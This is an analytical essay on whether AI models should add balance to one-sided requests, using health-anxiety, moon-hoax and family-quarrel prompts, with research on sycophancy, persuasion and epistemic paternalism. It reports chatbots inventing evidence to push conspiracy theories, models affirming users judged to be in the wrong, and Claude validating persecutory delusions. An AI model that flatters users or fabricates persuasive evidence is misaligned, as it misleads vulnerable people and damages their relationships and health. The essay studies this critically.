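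People enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them, but their attitudes shifted because it presented one-sided facts. Requested arguments can contain such facts without any flattery, so an assistant that listed reasons for the moon hoax in a dry, neutral tone could still make the woman more certain. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning about people's "blindness to sycophantic AI" and notes that the work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Participants tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, but it is harder to see a chatbot that way after telling it to take a side.

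*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in personal conflicts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a chatbot that took their side made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone whose sister has cut them off is in a similar situation, except that they have asked the assistant to take their side.

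The detail and tone of an answer may also matter. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs most. Participants also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, in many cases because they had misunderstood which side it was on. The researchers decided which side the AI took, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people choose the side themselves. But a requested argument is usually detailed, and the assistant has little reason to hedge.

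Agreeable chatbots don't always push people further apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which covers moral, financial and strategic decisions among others, a more sycophantic chat had almost no estimated effect on polarisation (a coefficient of −0.004). The effect was not statistically significant for any individual type of decision. Choosing what to do in a financial task is quite different from deciding what to believe about a political issue, so this doesn't invalidate the results on attitudes. But it suggests that those results may not apply to every kind of judgement.

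None of these chatbot experiments tests whether the same one-sided argument affects people differently when they openly ask for it than when a chatbot agrees with them unasked. The closest evidence comes from Leung and Urminsky's experiment with assigned search terms, but its participants had not asked anyone to argue a case.

Requested arguments could change people's minds more or less than arguments assigned at random. People who request one side know the arguments are slanted, and Enke's hint suggests that keeping the missing evidence in mind would help them correct for this. But they also chose the conclusion they want supported, so they may examine the arguments less carefully than people who were assigned them. The result could depend on when the experimenter measures belief, since people may forget that they asked for one side before they forget the arguments.

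## How do health fears, conspiracy theories and grievances differ?

The man with the headaches dreads the conclusion he asks about, the woman with the moon prompt already believes hers, and the person whose sister cut them off would be relieved if theirs were true. A convincing list may therefore frighten the man, make the woman more certain, and leave the third person less willing to call their sister. An assistant can also have much better information about some of these subjects than others. Published evidence shows roughly how rare brain tumours are and that astronauts landed on the moon, but nobody can look up who was at fault in a family quarrel.

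### Headaches and the fear of a tumour

The man may hope that none of the reasons on his list fit him, so that he can rule out a tumour. He may want reassurance but find it easier to ask about the tumour. Or he may just want to know, after two weeks of wondering. The same sentence could come from the medical student, or from a patient deciding which symptoms to mention to a doctor on Monday.

People took health fears to search engines long before they took them to chatbots. In *Cyberchondria* (2009), White and Horvitz used the title word to describe how concern about common symptoms can grow without good reason as people read search results. They first counted how often pages about headaches mentioned three possible explanations: tension, caffeine withdrawal and brain tumours. Tumours made up 3% of these mentions in a sample of 40 million web pages, but 26% in the top ten results of Microsoft's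 search engine, the same share as caffeine withdrawal. On a specialist health site, none of the mentions were of tumours.

About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, and headaches are extremely common, so even 3% is far too high for someone whose only symptom is a headache. If every page in the search results had been accurate, the selection would still have misled a reader who judged the odds by the number of mentions. An assistant that answers the man's prompt as written raises the tumour's share of mentions to 100%, because he hasn't asked about anything else.

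White and Horvitz then studied 11 months of browsing records from people who had agreed to share them. Of these people, 8,732 had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, such as a headache, a rash or chest pain. An automatic method found that in 5.3% of the sessions with such a search, the person went on to search for a serious illness or added a word such as "severe". In 7.4%, they moved to a harmless explanation instead. But the method missed many cases. When White and Horvitz read 250 of the remaining sessions, they found signs of escalation in 31%, which would bring the total to about a third of all sessions.

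That third includes sessions in which people named the illness before the symptom, or in the same query. The man's prompt is similar, since he mentions the headaches and the tumour in one sentence. Something had alarmed him before he wrote to the assistant, perhaps a search the week before or a colleague's diagnosis.

Some people seem more prone to escalation than others. Of 700 people whose searches moved towards either a serious illness or a harmless explanation, only 21 had searches that moved in both directions at different times. Part of that pattern could come from people repeatedly searching for the same symptom. Sessions that escalated were longer, and a larger share of their medical pages came from government, university and non-profit sites (25%, compared with 19% in sessions that moved to a harmless explanation). Reading good sources evidently doesn't prevent escalation, although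 it's unclear from the records whether the pages worried people or worried people read more pages.

White and Horvitz acknowledge that the records can't show whether people were worried, and some may only have been curious. To learn more about how people felt, they surveyed 515 Microsoft employees who searched for health information. About 39% had at some point feared that they had a serious condition when they had none, and 21% said that searching for symptoms often or always led them to read about serious illnesses. Fewer than 4% considered themselves hypochondriacs. Only about one in ten employees who received the survey completed it, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented.

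Researchers now tend to define cyberchondria more narrowly, as repeated searching that increases a person's distress and continues despite the harm. According to *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, a meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety, which is strong for research of this kind. But anxious people search more, and searching may also make people anxious, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the link is caused by searching.

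Much less is known about chatbots. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* suggests that quick, fluent and personal answers could make it easier to keep asking about symptoms, but says there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria. *Alexithymia and Cyberchondria*, a review of research on people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, found no studies of chatbots to include.

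Chatbots don't seem to make all patients equally anxious. In a Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, respondents who trusted AI more tended to report less of an increase in anxiety from using it (a correlation of −0.54). Trust may have made the answers reassuring, or people may have stopped trusting a chatbot that frightened them. The survey measured trust and anxiety at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

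### Why a soothing answer may not help either

A list of reasons may frighten the man, but reassurance can also feed health anxiety. *Cyberchondria in Older Adults and Its Relationship With Cognitive Fusion* describes a cycle in which checking brings temporary relief but keeps the anxiety going, which leads to more checking. *Cyberchondria and complexity* similarly treats the need for reassurance as part of what sustains the worry.

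Suppose a man who fears he has a brain tumour reads in an assistant's list of symptoms that tumour headaches can be worse in the morning. The next morning he pays attention to his head, which he wouldn't normally do, and notices a dull ache. He asks the assistant about morning headaches and gets another list, which mentions blurred vision, so he starts testing his eyesight. Each reply gives him another sensation to look for, and healthy people have most of these sensations from time to time.

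A soothing answer reinforces the fear more slowly. The assistant tells a man that his headaches are almost certainly harmless, and he feels better. That evening his head hurts again and he remembers the word "almost". He asks again, because it helped last time. If he wants certainty, no honest reply can satisfy him for long, since the chance of a tumour is never quite zero. White and Horvitz cite clinical research in which people with hypochondria said that even their doctors' reassurance failed to convince them. Unlike a doctor, a chatbot hasn't examined him, and he can ask it as often as he likes, at any hour.

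This probably doesn't happen to most people. In the browsing records, 78% of searches about a symptom came within two weeks of the first one, so most of these worries seem to have passed or been dealt with. Of the survey respondents whose searches had escalated, 67% said they rarely or never kept searching for the serious illness over weeks, months or years, and 7% said they often or always did. The man may need only one clear answer, but his first request looks the same whether he will ask once or forty times.

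If an assistant alarms him, he could lose more sleep and might get a scan he doesn't need. Reassuring him too readily could do him more harm if he is among the few who should see a doctor soon. Chest pain shows why an assistant can't simply play down every frightening explanation. Panic and indigestion can both cause it, but so can a heart attack, where early treatment may decide whether the patient lives. Doctors tell such cases apart partly by the patient's age and what the pain is like, and the headache prompt includes neither.

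### The moon landing and other conspiracy theories

The woman with the moon prompt may want something to show her husband, or want to know how good the evidence is before she brings it up at work. She may also enjoy knowing something others have missed. The same request could come from a debater, a teacher planning a lesson on bad arguments, or a son who wants to know what his mother has been watching before he visits her. It also isn't foolish to suspect a conspiracy, since some have turned out to be real.

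In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. The three later joined a larger team to test whether a chatbot could also increase that belief. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), describes four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it.

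The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief started at 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the conspiracy theory and rose by 13.6 when the chatbot argued for it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results, with belief falling by 12.9 points and rising by 11.9. The safeguards made little difference because the chatbot tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to.

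In an extreme example from the second experiment, one participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation in which GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

The results therefore depended on whether the AI was told to argue for or against the conspiracy theory, which the researchers decided in instructions that participants couldn't see. Neither the 2024 work nor these experiments show that talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory is good or bad for people in itself. The woman with the moon prompt chooses the direction herself when she asks for evidence of a hoax, and she could reverse it by asking how NASA's defenders explain the photographs.

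### True facts and false conclusions

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Conversations against the conspiracy theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points, while conversations in favour of it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations in favour, the model never really argued for the theory. It often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

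When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under this rule, the effect was still 64% as large as without it. Only 5.9% of all its claims for the theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the rule. Costello and colleagues compare this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. This is the best evidence so far on how persuasive a list of real photographs and missing tapes could be in arguing that the moon landings were faked. Getting the facts right would make such a list less persuasive, partly because some of the facts count against the theory, but it could still persuade.

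The fourth experiment compared four newer models, with instructions that explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Tried to argue for the theory | Average change in belief | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
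| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini and was at least as persuasive. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and refused outright in about 16%. That served participants well, since fact-checks rated as false 91% of the theories they had named. A debater who wanted a case for her own side would be less satisfied with that response, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would give it to her. Secretly deceiving a stranger with made-up evidence is a very different task from writing a brief on request.

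Some findings are reassuring. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Arguing against a theory also cut the share of people who would publish a post in favour of it by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by about 9 points at most.

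However, the woman who asks for evidence of a hoax would get a correction only if the assistant added one or she asked for it later. Participants got theirs straight away, along with an admission that the chatbot had misled them. Correcting her would also be harder if the list contained nothing false, because there would be no particular claim to withdraw.

People don't consistently prefer a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory over one that argues against it. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative, and considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. But in the pooled data from all four experiments, excluding conversations in which the model had not followed its instructions, they gave better ratings to the chatbot that argued against the theory.

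The experiments fit someone who is still making up their mind better than the woman who is sure. Costello and colleagues deliberately chose undecided people, because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, and left for future work whether a chatbot can entrench believers. Someone whose belief score starts at 90 has little room to move up, so the woman may be harmed more by what she stops considering than by any rise in her score. People who trusted AI moved further in either direction, while frequent users moved less.

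### Checking a false story

A sceptical friend might suggest searching online to check a claim. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023). They showed Americans popular news articles within two days of publication and asked whether each was true, while six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. They encouraged half the participants to search online before answering. This made those participants 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

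In a second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Among those who had correctly called a misleading article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called such an article true changed their answer to false. The researchers expected the effect to weaken once fact-checkers had had time to review the articles, but it was about the same when new participants judged them three to six months later. It also appeared with articles about COVID-19, a subject reputable news outlets were covering every day.

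The likely explanation is that searching for a false story can lead people into a data void, where the only sources on a topic are unreliable. Dubious publishers copy each other's stories, so a claim seems to have several independent sources. They also repeat distinctive phrases, and searching for one of these brings up more pages from similar publishers. In a fifth experiment, researchers recorded what Google showed each participant and found the effect mainly among those who got lower-quality results. The researchers didn't assign those results at random, so the people who got them may also have differed in what they typed or were inclined to believe.

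Other studies have found that searching helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and considered them less credible after an internet search. The earlier experiment in which people searched with an assigned goal also found that searching reduced belief in misinformation. The effect probably depends a great deal on what information is available. Engineers and historians have been answering moon-hoax claims for decades, so an ordinary search about Apollo would probably help the woman, though a search for a phrase from a hoax video might not.

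Wrongly supporting her could make her more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, even though little in her life depends on whether the landing was real. When the chatbot promoted one conspiracy theory in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people also became more inclined to believe others that it hadn't mentioned, and some of those could affect whether they vote or vaccinate their children. If the assistant refuses, she may take that as proof that AI companies are hiding something, and the teacher and the debater go without help. An assistant that dismissed every conspiracy theory would also occasionally be wrong. Of the theories people named, the fact-checks rated 2% as true and some of the rest as neither clearly true nor clearly false.

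### A sister who isn't there

Someone who asks an AI why their sister was wrong may want vindication, or may want help to stop thinking about it. Their parents may have kept telling them it was all their fault, and they may want someone to take their side for once. They may also be right, since some people who complain about a relative have been lied to, robbed or hit. A person preparing for mediation has a good reason to ask for the same arguments.

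An assistant hears only one party in all of these cases, but people often find fault with someone even when they have heard only that person's side. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Given the same one-sided accounts, the models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average. Across this and two other sets of messages, including one that described harmful or dishonest acts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

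Reddit voters are unlikely to have been wrong about half of these quarrels. Every post had a clear consensus against its writer, even though writers could tell the story in their own favor. Voters can still be wrong, and the models might have been right about some of the quarrels.

The experiments in the same paper, in which people became surer that they were right and less willing to make up, also tested what might weaken that effect. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or sided with the other person. The effect did not differ significantly with the reply's tone, warm or machine-like, or with whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. But the more objective people considered the adviser, the more a supportive reply persuaded them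 that they were right. A calm, neutral tone may therefore make a one-sided answer to the sister prompt more convincing.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Those who talked to the supportive model then scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they felt, and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. These effects were smaller than those in the imagined quarrels, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own lives.

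The results can't show that those 800 people were mistaken, because nobody heard the other side of their conflicts and the researchers had steered them towards fairly minor quarrels in which the blame was unclear. Part of the gap may also come from the comparison model, which did not take people's side and may have made them doubt themselves. Being less willing to apologise is a bad result for someone who behaved badly, but it is reasonable if the person has apologised too often.

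In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the supportive model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may help explain the effect. Answers to the sister prompt will mention the sister constantly, but only as the person who was wrong, and they might never include her reasons for cutting off contact.

### Verdicts and suspicions in real conversations

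Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used Claude models to screen and rate the conversations so that people didn't have to read them. Among other things, they looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the AI make a moral judgement for them.

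About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) was rated as having a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate problems were much more common and were concentrated in personal subjects. Counting every kind of moderate or severe problem, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% each for health and for society and culture, but less than 1% for software development. The three prompts would probably fall into the three subjects with the highest rates.

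These percentages measure the risk of harm, not harm itself. An AI that acts as the judge of right and wrong, or gives biased information, is rated a moderate problem, so doing what the sister prompt asks could count whether or not the user was misled. The classifiers also make mistakes, although more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

When Claude encouraged false beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and less often by inventing information. These beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In a family quarrel, this would mean confidently explaining that the sister is jealous, or that she cut off contact to punish someone, when the assistant has never heard from her and can't know. In conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called partners "narcissistic" or "manipulative" and told users they had to leave,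 and users seldom objected.

The most serious cases involved beliefs about persecution. Across 30 to 50 or more exchanges, users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch or a colleague's post, as signs that relatives, employers or intelligence agencies were working together against them. Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and rarely suggested talking to a professional. Users often asked whether they were crazy. The question could have led them to doubt their beliefs, but they treated each answer as further proof. The reply OpenAI recommends for the viewer who feels targeted by newscasters is meant to make room for that kind of doubt.

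Some of these people acted on what they had come to believe. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, including that the police were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. By their own accounts, some sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or lost money, and most still held their false beliefs. In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them. Many regretted it immediately, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see only the conversations, so they couldn't check what users had done or what happened next.

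Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. The researchers consider this a minimum, because people who act on a bad idea may never come back to tell the chatbot. Their study covered one assistant over one week and followed conversations rather than people.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe problem received a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted or made moral judgements against their own values, but the researchers often identified those cases by the regret users expressed. A company that relied on such ratings would have trouble noticing that its assistant was misleading people, since people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

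Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in their experiments. People rated the supportive replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Approval doesn't prove that a reply was bad, since someone whose sister really was cruel to them would also give a thumbs up to an assistant that recognised it.

If an assistant wrongly takes the user's side in a quarrel between sisters, the two may never speak again over something one phone call could have settled. If it wrongly questions a just grievance, the user may go back to someone who mistreats them, or conclude that nobody will believe them. Suspicions that sound like paranoia carry the same risks, because former partners do sometimes follow people and colleagues do sometimes conspire to get someone sacked. The assistant can't tell from one sentence about a sister whether the grievance is just.

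### The three prompts side by side

The table compares what is at stake in each request, including the cost of a mistake in either direction.

| | Headaches | Moon landing | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person may want | To rule the tumour out, to be comforted, or to be certain | Support for a belief, or a sense of how good the evidence is | Vindication, an ally, or a way to stop thinking about it |
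| Who else sends the same request | A medical student; a patient preparing for an appointment | A debater; a teacher; a worried relative | Someone in mediation; someone who really was mistreated |
| What the assistant can know | How rare tumours are, but not what a doctor would find | That the landing happened | Only one side's account |
| Most relevant evidence | Search records and surveys; almost nothing on chatbots | Experiments with undecided people | Experiments on real and imagined conflicts; ratings of real conversations |
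| Cost of too much support | Fear, repeated checking and unnecessary tests | A firmer false belief, which may spread to other theories | A lost chance to make up, or a message the person regrets |
| Cost of too much resistance | A delayed diagnosis, if the assistant dismisses a real warning sign | No help for the debater, and now and then a true theory dismissed | A return to someone who mistreats them |

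## Is an assistant justified in adding what the user did not ask for?

A judge can stop a jury from hearing about a defendant's past crimes, without asking the jurors, partly so that they reach a more accurate verdict. In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman used cases like this to argue that epistemic paternalism can be justified. The judge breaks a rule that sounds obvious, which *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes from Goldman's paper: when one person controls the evidence another will use to decide what to believe, the first should provide all the relevant evidence they easily can.

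An assistant answering the man with the headaches is in the second person's position. It can tell him in one sentence how rare brain tumours are, and by Goldman's rule it should. The paternalism Goldman defended withholds evidence, so the word is a poor fit for an assistant that adds evidence. The list the man asked for leaves out more than the longer answer would, though he chose the list and the jurors didn't choose what evidence they saw.

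The rule applies only to someone who is about to decide what to believe. The debater has nothing to decide about the moon landing, so the rule gives the assistant no reason to add anything to her brief.

Later philosophers widened the idea. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book that includes the chapter *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*. By his definition, as Bullock (2018) presents it in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and aims at least partly to improve their beliefs or understanding. Telling people things they would rather not hear can count, and Bullock's examples include health campaigns aimed at people who would rather not know how unhealthily they live, and doctors who give patients a diagnosis they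 don't want. On this definition, an unrequested sentence about tumour rates could be paternalistic even though it adds evidence.

### Applying the conditions to the prompts

Paternalism may still be justified. Ahlstrom-Vij puts the burden of proof on whoever interferes, who needs good reason to think that the other person's beliefs will improve. Sincerely believing that they will improve isn't enough. Bullock imagines someone who is convinced that a malevolent force reverses whatever they tell people, and so says that smoking is harmless to make the listener believe it is harmful.

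Ahlstrom-Vij also sets an alignment condition, which requires that the interferer's other reasons, such as the person's health or freedom, either favour interfering or be neutral. He prefers this to weighing gains in accuracy against other losses, because it is often unclear how to compare them. He imagines a government that controls the news and schools and removes everything misleading. Its citizens might hold many more true beliefs, but there would still be strong reasons not to give a government that much power.

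Adding balance to the debate brief would not improve the debater's beliefs, because she already knows the landing was real. It would also make the brief worse, because she would have to cut the addition or read part of her opponents' case aloud.

The assistant seems justified in adding information when it answers the tumour prompt, because the man probably overestimates his risk and the assistant knows how rare brain tumours are. The addition also serves his other interests, because he will act on what he believes. If he thinks a tumour is likely, he may lose more sleep or pay for a scan, and if he learns which symptoms need a doctor soon, he may go in time. But if he is caught in a cycle of checking and reassurance, a true and comforting sentence could keep the worry going. Adding it would then improve his beliefs but harm his health, so the two kinds of reason would conflict.

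The assistant has excellent grounds for thinking that the moon landing happened, but weaker grounds for thinking that the woman who suspects a hoax will believe it. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but they tested people who were undecided. The woman's other interests hardly matter here, unless she has made friends through the theory and would lose them by giving it up.

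The assistant can't meet the burden of proof for any claim about whether the sister was wrong, but it can for the much smaller claim that it has heard only one side. The requester's other interests could favor adding that point or leaving it out. With a fairer view of the sister, the requester might make a phone call that they are both glad of, or might go back to someone who used to hit them.

### What the assistant has to guess

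All of this assumes that the assistant knows who is asking and why, which a single line of text rarely shows. The case for telling the man with the headaches the odds is much the same whether he hopes to rule out a tumour or wants his fear confirmed, because he will act on his list either way. With the moon prompt, though, the case for adding anything depends on whether the reader will believe the answer or argue from it. Knowing that few people say they search to confirm a belief doesn't help much, because people can believe what they read without having set out to confirm anything.

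The company that trains an assistant also has to choose a policy for everyone who might send the same words. *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* (Croce, 2018) extends the question of who may interfere with other people's inquiry to groups and institutions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now face that question on a very large scale.

Suppose that 100 people send the moon prompt and that 80 of them want a debate brief, a lesson plan or something else that needs no correction. If the assistant adds one sentence saying that the evidence is weak, and each of the 80 spends five seconds reading and deleting it, they lose less than seven minutes in total. If it adds a long rebuttal that takes each of them two minutes to deal with, they lose 2 hours and 40 minutes. If it refuses, all 80 go without what they asked for. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why an assistant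 that knows very little about users' motives can still have good reason to add something short, since a wrong guess about those motives matters less when the addition takes less time to read and delete.

Strictly applied, the alignment condition rules out even the short sentence, because 80 people have a small reason not to want it. That seems too strict, and an example from Bullock suggests the same. Daphne knows that any child of hers could face up to a 25% risk of Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited illness. She agrees to a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and then decides she would rather not know the result. Her doctor has the result, which rules the disease out. Meanwhile, Daphne is preparing for a sick child and growing more anxious.

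Telling her would violate her reproductive autonomy, so the condition forbids it. Bullock thinks most of us would still judge that the benefits outweigh the harm. She also argues that the condition can never be fully met when someone interferes with a competent adult for that adult's own good. Adults have a claim to decide matters that are mainly their own, which she calls personal sovereignty, and this claim is always a reason against interfering. If so, we have to weigh that reason against the reasons for interfering.

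### Adults who would rather not know

The obvious objection to adding anything is that adults are entitled to choose what they read and to prefer comfort to accuracy. Smokers who roughly know the warnings on the packet, for example, may prefer not to look at them.

Bullock challenges defenders of epistemic paternalism to explain why better beliefs are worth having. One answer is that they improve people's lives, but false beliefs sometimes do that too. Placebos can relieve symptoms in patients who think they are getting a real drug, and people sometimes develop a drug's side effects just from hearing about them. If wellbeing is the point, a well-meaning assistant should sometimes leave a false belief alone or even encourage one. Suppose the sister has since died and no phone call is possible. The user may take some comfort in believing that she was to blame, and correcting that belief would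 give them the truth but little other benefit.

The other answer is that true beliefs are valuable in themselves. Bullock doubts that this is enough to justify overriding anyone's choices. She imagines someone who plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, so that you learn quantum mechanics without wanting to and without any effect on your wellbeing. You would have good reason to complain. The moon prompt is uncomfortably close to this, since little in the woman's life depends on whether or how astronauts got to the moon.

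Unlike the sleeper, who hadn't asked about physics, the woman has raised the subject of the moon landing and asked an assistant to tell her something about it. She is also awake, so she can skip an unwanted sentence at the end of the answer or argue with it. That sentence imposes much less on her than the lectures impose on the sleeper, so a smaller gain in accuracy may be enough to justify it.

The appeal to comfort also fails in the headache case, because the truth is probably better than what the man fears. The appeal is stronger for the few people whose headaches come with warning signs, but they are also the people who most need to see a doctor.

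In the quarrel, whether to believe the sister is to blame is only partly the requester's own decision, because it also affects the sister. Bullock describes personal sovereignty as covering choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. An assistant that mentions the sister's side may be doing so out of ordinary fairness to her, which is a different justification from the one paternalists offer and arguably an easier one to give.

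None of this supports lecturing people. The objection is meant to protect a user's choice not to hear the other side. Users make that choice when they say they know the other side and don't want to hear it, but they may not have made any choice if they only left it out of their request.

### Whether the user would approve afterwards

Another defence of a correction is that the person would be glad of it on reflection. If the man learned that his list had left out how rare tumours are, he would probably wish it had included that. But this defence covers everyone only if everyone, on reflection, wants their beliefs to follow the evidence. Kunda makes roughly that assumption in her account of motivated reasoning, since she argues that people bend their reasoning only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as objective.

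Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people were more likely to believe a claim their own evidence didn't favour when they thought the belief was morally valuable. In two surveys, 347 people rated how well their evidence supported claims such as that God exists or that genetically modified foods are safe to eat. They also rated whether believing each claim would make them more helpful to society or a better friend and relative. When people said that their evidence didn't favour a claim, they believed it only 17% of the time, but the figure was 43% for the fifth of claims that they considered most morally valuable to believe. They also generally felt justified in holding these beliefs.

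The next experiment tested whether people notice this kind of bias as it happens. Cusimano and Lombrozo had 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The studies used similar methods, but the first found that white customers left larger tips than other customers, and the second found no difference. Some participants learned only the study's purpose and methods, while others also learned its result.

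People who knew that the first study had found a racial difference rated its quality lower than those who didn't (3.49 versus 3.84 on a seven-point scale). Knowing the result made no difference to ratings of the other study. People who knew about the racial difference were also more likely to say that the thought that such beliefs are disrespectful had influenced their judgement. Across the whole experiment, 74% said that this concern had influenced them by the right amount.

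People usually think others are more biased than they are themselves. In a third experiment, with 700 people, those who declined to accept the racial difference rated themselves about as influenced by respect as everyone else. A fourth, with 800 people, used a study of puberty blockers for teenagers with gender dysphoria. Whether people accepted its findings depended partly on which mistake they thought would do more harm: giving the treatment to someone who later regrets it, or denying it to someone who needs it. Both sides knew this judgment had affected them, and about three-quarters of participants thought they had given each worry the right weight.

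So a user could recognise that their reasoning is slanted and see nothing to correct. Suppose the sister also cut off their mother, and the user thinks loyalty to the mother requires holding the sister responsible. An assistant that pointed out the bias would be telling the user something they already know. Cusimano and Lombrozo warn that people who feel justified in being biased will resist attempts to change their bias. They also leave open whether such people are making a mistake, because philosophers disagree about whether it can be right to demand more evidence for a harmful belief than for a harmless one.

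The exception does not extend to believing something because it makes life easier. Once Cusimano and Lombrozo controlled for moral value, practical benefits did not help predict what people believed, and people still thought others were more prone to wishful thinking than they were. Someone who blames the sister because it hurts less would probably not defend that as a reason, and neither would the woman with the moon prompt if she likes the hoax because it's exciting. The researchers chose moral beliefs as the most likely place to find people who knew about their own bias, and they say that even there people are sometimes unaware of it.

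The participants in the last three experiments had also read the evidence that they discounted, and nobody asked whether they would have preferred not to see it. A person can think a fact deserves little weight and still want to be told it, as presumably most people who pride themselves on their judgement would. The experiments are therefore evidence against an assistant repeatedly pressing a user to accept a correction, but much weaker evidence against it mentioning the missing fact once.

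### Advocates with nobody to answer them

One-sided reasoning can also be useful to other people. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that the function of human reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. On this view, it is normal for people who are arguing to look only for support for their own opinion, though it makes them poor investigators. If people who disagree do this and then talk to each other, each can concentrate on one case and rely on the others to find its faults.

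A residents' meeting about limiting new buildings to three storeys might go better if an assistant gives each person only the side they ask for. One neighbour asks for the case for the limit, another asks for the case against, and the meeting hears two good speeches. If the assistant insisted on balance, both neighbours would arrive with nearly the same cautious memo and each would have less to contribute. This is a drawback of having assistants add the other side by default.

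But the benefit comes from the other side's reply. Mercier and Sperber themselves say that reasoning in advance about how to defend an opinion can distort people's judgement and let false beliefs persist. The debater will hear a reply from another team, and the man in mediation will hear one from his sister. The woman reading about Apollo has only the assistant, which she has asked not to argue with her.

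Many private arguments eventually become public. She might show the list to her husband, and he might have an answer. But unless he knows something about photography, he will be trying to rebut a fluent page of technical claims from memory. And if she takes it to an online group of people who also think the landing was staged, nobody there will disagree with her. The social defence of one-sided arguments is a good one for other-directed requests, but it works for self-directed ones only if a capable opponent turns up later.

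### When justifications cost almost nothing

So far, the assistant has appeared as a bystander deciding whether to step in. A critic could object that it is already involved because it wrote the arguments.

*The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) starts from Kunda's point that people can hold a welcome belief only if they find reasons for it. When many people want the same belief, others compete to supply the reasons in return for money, attention or status. Williams's main example is partisan news in the United States. Much of this news is accurate. Newspapers, for instance, have given more coverage to scandals involving politicians from the party their readers oppose. The suppliers present themselves as impartial because their customers like to think of themselves as objective.

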